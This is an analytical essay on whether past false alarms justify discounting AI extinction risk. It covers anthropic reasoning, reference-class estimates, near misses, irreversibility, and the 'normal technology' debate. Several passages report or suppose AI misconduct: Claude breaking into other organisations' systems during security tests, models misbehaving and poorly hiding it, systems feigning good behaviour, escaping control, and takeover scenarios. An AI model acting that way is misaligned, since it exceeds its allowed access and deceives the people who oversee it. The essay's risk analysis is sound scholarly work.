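Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that people who estimate deadly risks from their own past will systematically get figures that are too low. ("Anthropic" here means "to do with observers" and has no connection with the AI company.) Their simplest example runs as follows:

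1. In a given million years, there is a 50 per cent chance of an enormous volcanic eruption. If it happens, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving.
2. People can be alive afterwards in two ways. Either there was no eruption, which has a 50 per cent chance, or there was one and they survived it, which has a 5 per cent chance.
3. Of the 55 per cent of cases with survivors, only 5 had an eruption. That is one in eleven, or about 9 per cent.
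4. Survivors who judge the danger by their own history will therefore tend to put it at 9 per cent when it is really 50, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

The factor grows without limit as the disaster becomes deadlier. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues concluded that "we should have no confidence" in estimates based on history. They called the region of unobservable disasters the anthropic shadow.

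They were mainly concerned with natural dangers such as asteroids, eruptions and exploding stars, and noted that deep history is seldom much use for estimating man-made ones. They made an exception for particle colliders, which physicists had argued were safe because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon for billions of years without destroying them. They thought this argument should reassure nobody, because if the Earth had been destroyed, no physicists would have existed to make it. Evidence from distant stars, which Giddings and Mangano used to rule out dangerous black holes, is less open to this objection, since people on Earth could have noticed that those stars were missing.

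If this reasoning is sound, the record of extinction alarms is no evidence of how often such alarms are right, because no one would be left to record a correct one. Defenders of the panic argument could not then use the record to reassure anyone.

### The case against it

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that the fact that they could not have had different evidence does not by itself change what they should believe.

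In one of Thomas's examples, a woman fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only large fish, and she can't infer from this how many small ones there are. People who find no extinctions in their past seem to be in her position. But if somebody had carefully designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes would be good evidence that the pond had no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone does not settle what she can learn.

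Thomas then imagines Jill, who studies the Earth's history from Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She learns that eruptions have been rare on Earth and that none has ended life. Because she would have existed whatever happened on Earth, she can conclude that eruptions are unlikely, just as she would conclude from a long run of tails that a coin seldom lands heads. Jack, on Earth, knows the same facts. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and that has no bearing on volcanoes. So Jack should draw the same conclusion.

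Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but thinks it solves the wrong problem. It shows what survivors would probably see if the chance of an eruption were 50 per cent, but survivors need to work out how likely eruptions are from what they have seen.

A longer history shows the difference. Suppose there were eleven periods of a million years each, with one eruption that people survived, and compare the theory that the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 with the theory that it is 1 in 11.

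- People had about a 39 per cent chance of lasting eleven periods if the figure is 1 in 11, but only about a 0.14 per cent chance if it is 1 in 2. Their survival favours the lower figure by about 280 to 1.
- Among people who do last that long, about 39 per cent would see exactly one eruption if the figure is 1 in 2, against 10 per cent if it is 1 in 11. This favours the higher figure by about 4 to 1.
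- Taken together, the evidence favours the lower figure by about 72 to 1.

People would also get the lower figure by simply counting eruptions. Thomas accuses Ćirković and colleagues of considering the second effect and leaving out the first. This mistake is called base-rate neglect, and a doctor makes it when judging a test result without considering how common the disease is.

Thomas admits that one step is controversial, because disasters change how many people ever live, and on some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world, that number affects the probabilities. Thomas thinks people should not have to wait for philosophers to settle this before reasoning about coins in the ordinary way.

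A defender of the shadow could object that the universe may contain so many inhabited planets that some would survive almost any level of risk, so the existence of survivors shows nothing. But Jack knows that the Earth in particular survived, which is more than knowing that some planet did. Thomas compares this to a man studying the Mediterranean diet. If the man seeks out ten hundred-year-olds who follow the diet, he learns little about it, because he could have found ten even if it were unhealthy. He learns a lot if he instead picks ten followers when they are young and they all reach a hundred. The objection would work only if the Earth had been selected because it survived, and Jack has no good reason to think it was.

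Thomas has the better argument, so defenders of the panic argument may count humanity's survival as evidence. But ten cases are weak evidence. If each technology had carried a 20 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would still have had an 11 per cent chance of surviving all ten, which is too high to rule out that level of risk. Ten survivals can rule out much higher risks. If ten prophets had each been 90 per cent sure of doom, and the true risks had been that high, the chance of all ten prophecies failing would have been one in ten billion. At 5 per cent each, the chance of ten survivals is about 60 per cent, so survival is consistent with that estimate.

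### Two hundred thousand years of survival

The claim that the base rate is zero sounds stronger than ten cases could make it, probably because people also have in mind how long humanity has existed. That long survival is relevant evidence about natural dangers. Thomas considers the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has lasted, which is about a million times as likely if the natural risk of extinction is 1 in 100 million a year as it is if the risk is 7 in 100,000. *Extinction of the human species*, a research review by ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), cites an estimate from the longer history of the genus *Homo* that puts natural risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. Even this may be less comforting than it sounds, because the review also cites a warning that modern civilisation has weaknesses our ancestors' way of life lacked.

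For almost all of human history, people had no invention that could have killed everyone. Their survival is good evidence about the risk of extinction from volcanoes, but it is very little evidence about the risk from hydrogen bombs or AI.

### An estimate from zero cases

If the right starting figure for a new invention isn't zero, what is it? The fullest attempt to answer this is by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a rough set of calculations from 2023. He begins with an opinion that covers every possible rate of extinction from 0 to 100 per cent, leans towards the two extremes, and averages 50 per cent. Statisticians call it a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, and it counts for as much as one past case. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is

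0.5 / (1 + n) = 1 / (2 + 2n)

For ten inventions this is 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent. The formula is the same as the transfer-weight formula when every past case has full weight and no alarm has proved right.

Freitas-Groff also calculates how high the rate could be before survival became very surprising. If each invention has a chance r of causing extinction, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 1 per cent gives

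r = 1 − 0.01<sup>1/n</sup>

which is about 37 per cent for ten inventions. He labels this the 99th percentile, which could mislead a reader into thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that the true rate is higher. It means that if the rate were 37 per cent, only one planet in a hundred would get through ten inventions. Starting from his own Beta prior, the chance that the rate is above 37 per cent comes to only about 0.2 per cent.

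He went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story about an extinction-like catastrophe. They fell into about ten distinct categories. When he counted each invention separately, he got about 91, and the estimate fell to 0.5 per cent. For a third estimate, he took the share of today's emerging technologies that have a plausible claim to threaten extinction and applied it to the past, which gave 5.9 per cent. So the answer changes more than tenfold depending on whether, for example, the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb count as one invention or two.

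These are inventions that he thinks a reasonable observer might have feared, but he did not check whether anyone had. His 4.5 per cent is therefore not the rate at which extinction alarms prove right, and a list compiled from recorded warnings would be different.

Anyone making such a list also has to decide how long an invention must exist without causing extinction before it counts as safe. Nuclear weapons haven't killed everyone, but they still exist, and nobody has built a cobalt bomb. Freitas-Groff uses two fixed periods, the first ten and the first fifty years after an invention. The figures above are for ten years. For fifty years, the estimate from categories rises slightly, to 5 per cent, apparently because fewer inventions are old enough to count.

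The starting opinion affects the result even more than the count does. The table applies the same method to other starting opinions, with no extinctions in the record.

| Estimate before looking at the record | Past cases this opinion is worth | After 10 inventions | After 91 inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Freitas-Groff) | 1 | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2 | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 10 | 25% | 5.0% |
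| 1% | 1 | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% | 0.5% |

After ten inventions, the highest estimate in the table is about 275 times the lowest, although everyone has seen the same record. Survival lowers all the estimates but can't show whose starting estimate was right. Freitas-Groff expects his own figure to be too high, because it starts from even odds and ignores everything else, including how long humans have been around. Humanity's long history is a weak reason to start lower, since surviving the Ice Age has little to do with inventions. A better reason is that most machines plainly couldn't kill everyone.

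### Other classes to put AI in

Freitas-Groff based his calculations on more than inventions. The table gives his results for the chance of human extinction within fifty years of the arrival of AI with greater general intelligence than people. He chose how much weight each calculation has in the averages.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species displaced by more capable ones | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
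| Known threats of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Defective products | Nearly 0 | 59% | 2.3% |

He gives most weight to the first class. Although he doesn't mention it, this class avoids the selection effect, because people can dig up the bones of other species that died out. About half of all species of very large animals went extinct within some thousands of years of the arrival of humans, a cleverer species. But the seven other living species of great ape are also clever compared with most animals, and as far as he knows none of them has wiped out another species. Dividing that half by the eight great ape species, including humans, gives 6 per cent. Dividing it by all 450 or so primate species gives about 0.1 per cent.

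Whether to divide at all depends on whether advanced AI would relate to people as people did to mammoths, or as gorillas do to their neighbours. The two sides disagree mostly about this, so they can't use the class to settle it. Freitas-Groff leans towards thinking these figures are too low, because AI might be far more capable than any animal. On the other side, he notes that people may get to design AI, while mammoths had no say in the design of humans.

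The figures for known threats, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons, are far lower. He thinks these are probably too low for AI, because a system with a goal, unlike an asteroid, could go on to act against the survivors. They could also be too high, because scientists have good evidence that a large enough asteroid could threaten human survival, and nobody has comparable evidence about AI.

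He combines the classes in different ways and gets a chance of extinction from AI by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03 and 4 per cent. He concludes that the case for concern doesn't have to be speculative, but that most of the classes don't support a probability of doom above 50 per cent. The second conclusion is safer, because the first depends on accepting classes that he admits he chose and weighted by judgement. He asks readers not to treat the numbers as final.

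He also estimated that AI would come to control between 5 and 60 per cent of the resources now available to people. If that is roughly right, we should give warnings about loss of control a higher starting probability than warnings about extinction. However, the estimate is based partly on the share of wealth and spending that governments and companies control, and people run those.

### Near misses

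No one can look back on their own extinction, but survivors can study near misses. The blog post *Datasets that change the odds you exist* (Dynomight, 2024) works through the best-known example, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Suppose that someone looking back just after the crisis ended judged that it had a 25 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. If there are four such crises in a century, the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year.

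Sixty-two years then passed without such a war. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of that is about 54 per cent, so it is not very surprising. How much it should lower the estimate of the annual risk depends on how sure the person was at first. Someone who was very unsure should go from 1 per cent to about 0.64 per cent, while someone almost certain of the original figure should go only to 0.99 per cent. Dynomight agrees with Thomas that it makes no difference whether a war would have killed the person making the estimate. If the odds are the same, the calculation is the same for a game with a revolver as for one with coloured marbles.

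Near misses can also show that people are bad at judging near misses. *nuclear war anthropics*, an online discussion, quotes someone who would have put a chance of maybe 25 per cent on many of the occasions when nuclear war seemed close, and who then noticed that the chances add up. With ten such occasions, the chance of avoiding war every time is

0.75<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.06

or about 6 per cent. Either the world was lucky or some of the misses weren't very near, and the person quoted began to doubt the estimates.

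It is often unclear whether a near miss is evidence of danger or of safety. If a warning system reports missiles that aren't there and an officer works out the mistake in time, one reader will see a war that almost happened and another a safeguard that worked. Moreover, ÓhÉigeartaigh considers a nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly, so a count of near misses would help to estimate the chance of war but would leave most of the question about extinction open.

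The incidents in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems during security tests might loosely count as near misses for AI. To get a probability from them, we would need to know how many such incidents to expect for every real loss of control. Nobody knows whether that number is ten or ten million, or whether such incidents are related to loss of control at all.

### Catastrophes short of extinction

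Insurers estimate the chance of a flood larger than any on record from how quickly floods become rarer as they get larger. Perhaps the same method could estimate the chance of a disaster that kills more people than any on record. There are many terrible cases to draw on. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that the influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population, and that diseases carried by European colonists killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas. Some cases now look less severe than they once did. Ćirković and colleagues wrote that the eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago perhaps left only about a thousand people alive, but according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, more recent evidence makes it unlikely that humanity came so close to extinction.

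Freitas-Groff uses a calculation of this type for terrorist attacks with biological weapons. It assumes that attacks become rarer by a constant factor each time the number of deaths grows tenfold. If so, about 1 attack in 90,000 would kill eight billion people. That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption, because no attack has come anywhere near that size and the calculation extrapolates from much smaller attacks.

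He did the same with harm that reports have linked to AI systems. A bell-shaped curve gave practically no chance of eight billion deaths in any given year, while a curve that allows for rare, enormous events put the chance as high as 1 in 10,000. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit to the data, and he calls the results "very tenuous".

More data would not fix the main weakness. We can learn something about catastrophic influenza years from mild ones, because both have the same kind of cause. But a fatal crash in a self-driving car has a different kind of cause from an AI takeover, so counting more crashes would hardly help us estimate the chance of a takeover.

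## What changes when the harm cannot be undone

People have usually learned something from disasters short of extinction and used it to prevent the next one, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. People's record of recovering from harmful technologies might therefore be no guide to AI, which would be a reason to raise the estimated danger. The permanence of extinction might also mean that a much smaller chance of it is enough to act on, which would affect what people should do about the danger but not how large it is.

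### Noticing damage and correcting it

In 1957 a West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. By late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked it to a sudden rise in babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and the company withdrew it. The drug had harmed more than 10,000 babies. In 1962 the United States, where a sceptical official had kept thalidomide off the market, began requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked.

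Correction took far longer with leaded petrol. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s to stop engines knocking. Refinery workers in New Jersey died of lead poisoning in 1924, but sales stopped only briefly. Lead from exhaust fumes slightly lowered the intelligence of millions of children, which was much harder to notice than a missing limb. The United States started phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for ordinary cars in 1996.

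Neither correction helped the people already harmed. But in both cases somebody noticed the damage, found the cause and removed it while nearly everyone was still alive. Some warnings about technology look exaggerated in hindsight partly because the technology was dangerous at first and people then made it safer.

### Why trial and error might fail

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and whether the victims could recover. A world war with conventional weapons would threaten everyone, but humanity could recover from it. Genocide can permanently destroy a people while the rest of humanity survives. An existential risk is both global and permanent. Bostrom defined it as one that would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

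His argument about these risks runs roughly as follows:

1. People learned to manage epidemics, car accidents and poisonous foods by trial and error, because such things have happened many times.
2. After an existential disaster, nobody could use the experience to do better.
3. So people can't deal with existential risks by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it.
4. They have to foresee new dangers and be willing to take decisive preventive action, including bearing its costs.

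Step 3 doesn't quite follow, because although nobody can learn from extinction, people might learn from smaller failures with the same cause. Bostrom accepts this for asteroids, since impacts by small meteors help scientists estimate the chance of a large one. But he thinks most serious existential risks have no such precedent. Trial and error therefore fails only where small failures don't come first, or where people don't learn enough from them.

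Foresight can also fail. In 2002, Bostrom listed ways humanity might come to a sudden end, roughly from most to least likely. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. He had in mind self-copying robots the size of bacteria that could eat the biosphere. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, below nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion. Still, nobody has built such robots in the 24 years since, and a government that had taken costly action against the top item at the time might well have picked the wrong target.

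### Betting everything

Scott Alexander made a similar argument in "Kelly Bets on Civilization" (2023), using a rule for gamblers that John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published in 1956. Suppose a coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time, and a gambler who bets on heads doubles the stake or loses it. Betting everything on every toss gives the highest average result, about 58 times the starting sum after ten tosses. But a single tail ruins the gambler, and the chance of ten heads in a row is

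0.75<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.06

or about 6 per cent. The other 94 per cent of such gamblers end up with nothing. Kelly's rule for this coin is to bet half of one's money each time. The money then grows by about 14 per cent per toss over a long run, and no single loss is fatal.

Alexander agreed that technology has been an excellent bet, even though some inventions did harm. But he thought developing something that could destroy the world means betting everything, which a sensible gambler never does, even at good odds.

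Taken literally, the rule against risking total loss forbids far too much. It is right for a gambler who values money by its logarithm. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, such a gambler would refuse even a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing everything. A civilisation that reasoned this way could not run a particle collider unless physicists proved that the risk of catastrophe was exactly zero. A gambler can also avoid the risk by not betting, but a civilisation that gave up AI would still be exposed to pandemics and other dangers that AI might help to prevent.

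AI companies also release a series of models rather than making one enormous bet. They could release a slightly more capable model only after the last one had turned out well. That would follow the spirit of Kelly's rule, provided that humanity would lose only a small part of its stake if a model went wrong.

### The reply that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to have time to correct their mistakes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Companies have to turn a new method into products, and people then have to reorganise their work around those products. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station,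 because factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their factories.

Slow adoption matters for safety because organisations usually try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the order too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never be given control of anything that could kill everyone. A system that only pretended to behave well might pass these tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to make it easier to detect.

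The history of some industries also supports their view. Steamboat, mining and aviation companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them pay for the consequences. More recently Cruise, a self-driving car company, expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, a more cautious rival.

Kapoor and Narayanan mainly propose resilience, the ability of a society to absorb a shock and keep working. Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, uses computer security as an example. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, companies improved their software, issued repairs faster and paid people to report flaws. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a while, when fifteen-year-olds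 could bring down leading websites. They don't expect the arrival of AI to be smooth by default either, and they want much more help for schools, hospitals and power grids.

In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated the argument with Rishi Bommasani, an AI policy researcher, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They call resilience the most neglected defence. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test for it regularly. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents had produced.

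The argument from slow adoption doesn't cover every danger. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. So can a system that escapes control inside the company that built it. Claude, for example, broke into other organisations' systems during security tests.

Resilience has limits too. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack because its staff are still there to do it, but nobody would be left to recover from a disaster that killed everyone. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA could help earlier, by stopping an engineered germ before it was made, whether a person or an AI designed it.

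### Would smaller failures come first?

Most of this dispute depends on the factual question of whether AI would cause serious failures that people survive before it caused any catastrophe that nobody could undo.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. About two thirds of the underlying disagreements were over forecasts or over what causes what, and only 11 per cent were over values. In one comparison, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree over whether AI will become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether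 people could recover from its failures. LeCun argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, while Yampolskiy answers that existential risks offer no second chance. The podcast's guests are not a random sample of experts, but this disagreement does seem to be about facts.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, expects much less time for correction. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will do things the "normal technology" view assumes AI can't. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 article written jointly with Narayanan and Kapoor, some members of the project said that progress would be continuous but would speed up sharply around the time AI automated AI research. So even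 in their view smaller failures could come first, but perhaps too soon before the fatal one to help prevent it. By comparison, it took four years to get thalidomide off the market and more than seventy to get lead out of American petrol.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that people would get plenty of warning. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would presumably want to keep them alive. To do without them, it would need automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and people could step in at each stage of building these. This argument is a good reason to doubt that a system with long-term plans would kill everyone soon. It is less reassuring about a system that doesn't care whether it survives, or about terrorists who use AI to design a germ. It also assumes that people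 would step in at one of these stages, but in gradual disempowerment they could notice each stage and continue anyway.

A reader can work out how much early failures would matter. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone if nobody corrected its faults in time. Suppose also that there is an 80 per cent chance that a serious but survivable failure would come first, and a 75 per cent chance that people would then fix the fault. The chance of extinction falls to

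10% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.75) = 4%

If the chance of an early failure is only 20 per cent, the result is 8.5 per cent. The two readers' answers differ by a factor of two, although both readers agree on how dangerous uncorrected AI would be and how well people respond to warnings.

The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training after their models misbehaved, which is how correction is supposed to work, but Anthropic took seven months to find one of Claude's break-ins. These models also hid their actions poorly or didn't try to hide them, whereas a system like the one in "AI 2027" might cause no small failures.

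Correction also gets harder if AI becomes much more capable than the people checking it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is unlikely in most areas. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be. If so, people have less reason to rely on staying ahead of the systems they supervise.

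### How much danger a discount leaves

Suppose the record of past panics justifies cutting an estimate of the chance of extinction from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. About 8 billion people are alive, so the expected number of deaths falls from

8,000,000,000 × 0.05 = 400,000,000

to

8,000,000,000 × 0.005 = 40,000,000

The figure of 40 million deaths is an average over the possible outcomes, not a prediction. It is roughly twice the number who died in the First World War, so a tenfold discount can be correct and still be no reason to dismiss the danger.

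It doesn't follow that every measure against the danger is worthwhile. The table gives the expected deaths at different estimates of the risk, and how many a measure would prevent if it removed a tenth of that risk.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Prevented by removing a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 million | 40 million |
| 0.5% | 40 million | 4 million |
| 0.05% | 4 million | 400,000 |
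| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 800 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | Less than 1 |

Suppose that such a measure would also delay new medicines, leading to a million deaths. It would still be worthwhile if the risk were 5 or 0.5 per cent, but at 0.05 per cent it would do more harm than good. So the discount can change which measures make sense, even when some effort is worthwhile at either estimate.

Some people who warn about AI don't need an argument from small probabilities. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would put the chance that AI wipes out humanity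 within twenty years at 10 per cent. Cutting Hinton's figure tenfold would leave a 1 per cent chance, or 80 million expected deaths.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the calculation. They think AI offers neither a useful reference class, such as the past car accidents an insurer can use, nor a precise model, such as a poker player can use to work out the odds from the cards. They call a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle whether it is. An asteroid called YR4 posed a similar kind of risk. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then ruled out a collision.

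The probabilities given for extinction from AI are mostly guesses. But astronomers were right to keep watching the asteroid 2024 YR4 when its estimated chance of hitting Earth was 2 per cent. Bostrom makes a similar point about the first atomic bomb test. The bomb could not in fact have ignited the atmosphere, but he counts the test as a risk at the time because people have to decide on the basis of what they know. Somebody who refuses to put a number on the danger from AI still has to decide what to do about it, and doing nothing is sensible only if the danger is small or nothing would help.

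### Pascal's mugging

An unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to return the next day with ten times the money. The man thinks the chance of this is far below one in ten, so he refuses. The stranger then raises the offer until the reward, multiplied by the tiny chance of getting it, is worth more than the wallet. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that the possibility of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

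Critics say the stakes argument for worrying about AI works the same way. If a large enough harm makes up for any lack of evidence, anyone can win an argument by claiming that something will kill everybody. Richards and colleagues point out that an infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. They ask why people who accept this reasoning don't stop all AI research at once or bomb data centres, and suspect that most AI researchers privately consider extinction a remote possibility. They may be right, but researchers could also keep working because they expect less careful rivals to continue without them.

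The deaths of 8 billion people would be a finite harm, so a low enough probability does make the expected deaths negligible. At one chance in a trillion, the figure is 0.008. The mugging becomes a serious problem when people also count future generations, as Bostrom suggests they might. If 10<sup>17</sup> people could live in the future, the same one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction costs an expected

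10<sup>17</sup> × 10<sup>−12</sup> = 100,000

lives. Almost any story about extinction would then deserve attention. With probabilities that small, it is also hard to know which action is the safer one. Banning AI might prevent an extinction, or it might cause one by preventing the discovery of a vaccine.

A 0.5 per cent chance of extinction is far too large to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging if there is some evidence for it. But people can also pick such a figure because it sounds modest and nobody can disprove it. Multiplying it by 8 billion people then gives a number that looks more impressive but is still a guess.

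Richards and colleagues cite the relatively small amount governments spend on deflecting asteroids as a model of sensible priorities. An asteroid large enough to threaten humanity hits the Earth only about once in 100 million years, or roughly one chance in a million per century. Governments still pay astronomers to look for dangerous asteroids, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid to test whether the impact would change its course. By that standard, a 0.5 per cent risk would deserve far more effort than asteroids get.

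### The cost of acting on a false alarm

Precautions against a harm that would never have happened can also kill people. The usual example is civilian nuclear power. Narayanan and Kapoor write that fear of accidents caused a powerful backlash in many countries, and that most people think the backlash badly limited the technology's potential. Coal, mainly through air pollution, kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power has, even counting Chernobyl. If fear led countries to burn coal instead of building reactors, that choice may have killed a great many people and added to climate change.

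How much of this to blame on fear is disputed. Hansen and Tickner attribute more of it to rising costs, but the two are hard to separate, since opposition brought lawsuits and stricter rules that raised costs. France built dozens of reactors despite large protests, so fear was not decisive everywhere. Some of the rules that made reactors expensive probably also made them safer. Most opponents feared accidents and waste rather than extinction, so nuclear power is mainly an example of what can be lost by acting on fears of lesser harms.

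People who want strict rules for AI can answer that a mistaken rule is easier to undo than extinction. In the 1990s, for example, the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials undid most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. Kapoor and Narayanan, who tell this story to warn against overreaction, doubt that strict controls on AI would be so easy to remove. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no comparable bottleneck. They think governments trying to keep powerful AI from most people would therefore need ever more control over what companies release and researchers publish.

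Some of that damage could be permanent, such as the death of a patient waiting for a delayed medicine. If a few governments or companies used their control of AI to rule everyone else permanently, that could meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason for caution about restrictions as well as about AI.

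The objection is weaker against measures that impose little burden. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support early warning systems, mandatory reports of serious incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers, which they expect to help however AI develops. A low probability of extinction could justify these measures. Banning open models, which anyone can download and run, would need much stronger evidence, because it would also stop much harmless use and useful research.

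### What each side has to show

Defenders of the stakes argument need to base their probability of extinction on evidence about AI itself, rather than on how terrible extinction would be or how many people fear it. They must also show that their proposed measure would reduce the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would make things worse, partly because many products would then share the same weaknesses and few outsiders could do safety research. If they are right, multiplying by the 8 billion lives at stake strengthens the case against such limits.

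Opponents have to show that the probability is low enough for the costs to outweigh the benefits, that the measure wouldn't work, or that people can safely wait. In the example of the measure that costs a million lives and removes a tenth of the risk, the two sides balance at a probability of

1,000,000 / (8,000,000,000 × 0.1) = 0.00125

or 0.125 per cent. Someone who starts at 5 per cent would have to lower their estimate fortyfold to reach it. The panic record could do that only for a person whose estimate came almost entirely from other people's alarm.

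A more promising argument is that people can safely wait. It requires good reason to think that dangerous systems will first fail in ways that people survive and recognise, with enough time afterwards to correct them. Governments could then rely on cheap measures for now and hold back the strict ones until such a failure occurred. But they would have to decide beforehand what counts as one, because companies that had invested heavily in AI would have a strong incentive to call any failure a minor fault.
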